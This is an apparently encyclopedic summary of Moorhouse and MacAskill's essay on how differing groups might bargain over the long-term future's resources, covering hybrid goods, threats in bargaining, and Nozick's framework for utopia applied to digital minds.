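*Convergence and Compromise* is an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to aim at that range, but they are more hopeful about bargains between people whose aims remain different. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

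In the main example, most people want something like an ordinary utopia, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy we can reach, both get nearly everything they hoped for. Whether this division works depends on what each side wants. Suppose there are 100 galaxies. One group, the maximisers, wants as many blissful digital minds as possible, so each galaxy gives them 1% of their ideal outcome. The other group, the humanists, might want any of several things.

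| What the humanists want | A possible arrangement | Humanists get | Maximisers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy of flourishing humans | 1 galaxy for humans, 99 for digital minds | 100% | 99% |
| As many flourishing humans as possible | 50 galaxies each | 50% | 50% |
| As many people as possible who carry on human culture, on computers or not | 100 galaxies of blissful digital people who carry it on | 80% | 80% |
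| No digital minds anywhere | 1 galaxy for humans, 99 for digital minds | 0% | 99% |

*Invented figures for how much of its ideal each group achieves.*

The division works in the first row because humanists need so little. In the second row, every extra galaxy for one side is one fewer for the other, so the two percentages always add up to 100. The third row shows what Forethought calls a hybrid good, which lets the same resources serve both views. The maximisers get only four-fifths of their ideal, perhaps because maintaining human culture takes computing power, but both sides do better than under an equal split.

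In the last row, no division can satisfy the humanists, because they object to how other beings live even in galaxies that humans will never visit. That is an external preference, and a utilitarian who follows Dworkin would refuse to count it. Most people may be easier to satisfy, since the typical participant's ideal civilisation in the population experiments would fit comfortably on one planet. But most respondents in the AIMS survey supported a global ban on sentient AI. If they wanted a permanent ban everywhere, and not just caution about a dangerous technology, they would belong in the last row.

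Moorhouse and MacAskill expect bargains to be hardest between two groups that each want as much as possible of what they value, even if their ideals look alike. They give the example of two people who both value worship but follow different gods. Each might strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other, because no single act of worship would serve both gods. Two groups that each want as much as possible of the best experience, but disagree about which experience that is, could be in the same position, since a computer running one experience can't be used for the other.

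Bargaining also allows threats. If one side cares about suffering and the other doesn't, the second can threaten to create suffering unless it gets more galaxies. Forethought considers this a serious danger because, on many moral views, even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A majority might also ban what a minority values, or a small group might seize enough power that it doesn't need to bargain. Forethought hopes that advanced AI could make contracts impossible to break, but doubts whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

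### Letting people choose where to live

Nozick proposed a way of sharing that doesn't need anyone to decide the division. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that no single kind of life could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He therefore thinks the best society would be a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like, provided that anyone can leave and no community forces its way of life on others. Communities that nobody wanted to live in would empty, and others would copy the ones that worked. Karnofsky's waiting room, with its doors to different worlds, is a similar arrangement on a smaller scale.

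The framework would meet several objections people raise to unfamiliar futures. Nobody would have to give up pain, jokes or a body, and those who wanted to could try living as digital minds and report back to their friends. Change would happen in steps, starting with volunteers. But Nozick recognised that the framework can't satisfy everyone. He distinguished between people who want to live in their own utopia, those who want to persuade everyone to join it, and "imperialistic" utopians who want to force everyone in. Humanists who want no digital minds anywhere and successionists who want no humans to remain are both imperialistic in this sense.

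Digital minds would also strain the framework because they could be copied quickly. Shulman and Bostrom saw fast copying as a threat to a shared basic income, and it would also threaten any rule that gave communities resources according to their population. The founders would have to agree on limits to copying, or on a guaranteed share for each community, before the copying started.

Nozick also worried about children, who don't choose the community they are born into. He thought they needed to learn about the alternatives, but their parents might want to keep them from hearing about a freer community. Makers of digital minds could keep children from leaving more effectively, by creating them with no wish to leave. A right to leave would do little for such children unless the framework also restricted what their makers could build into them.
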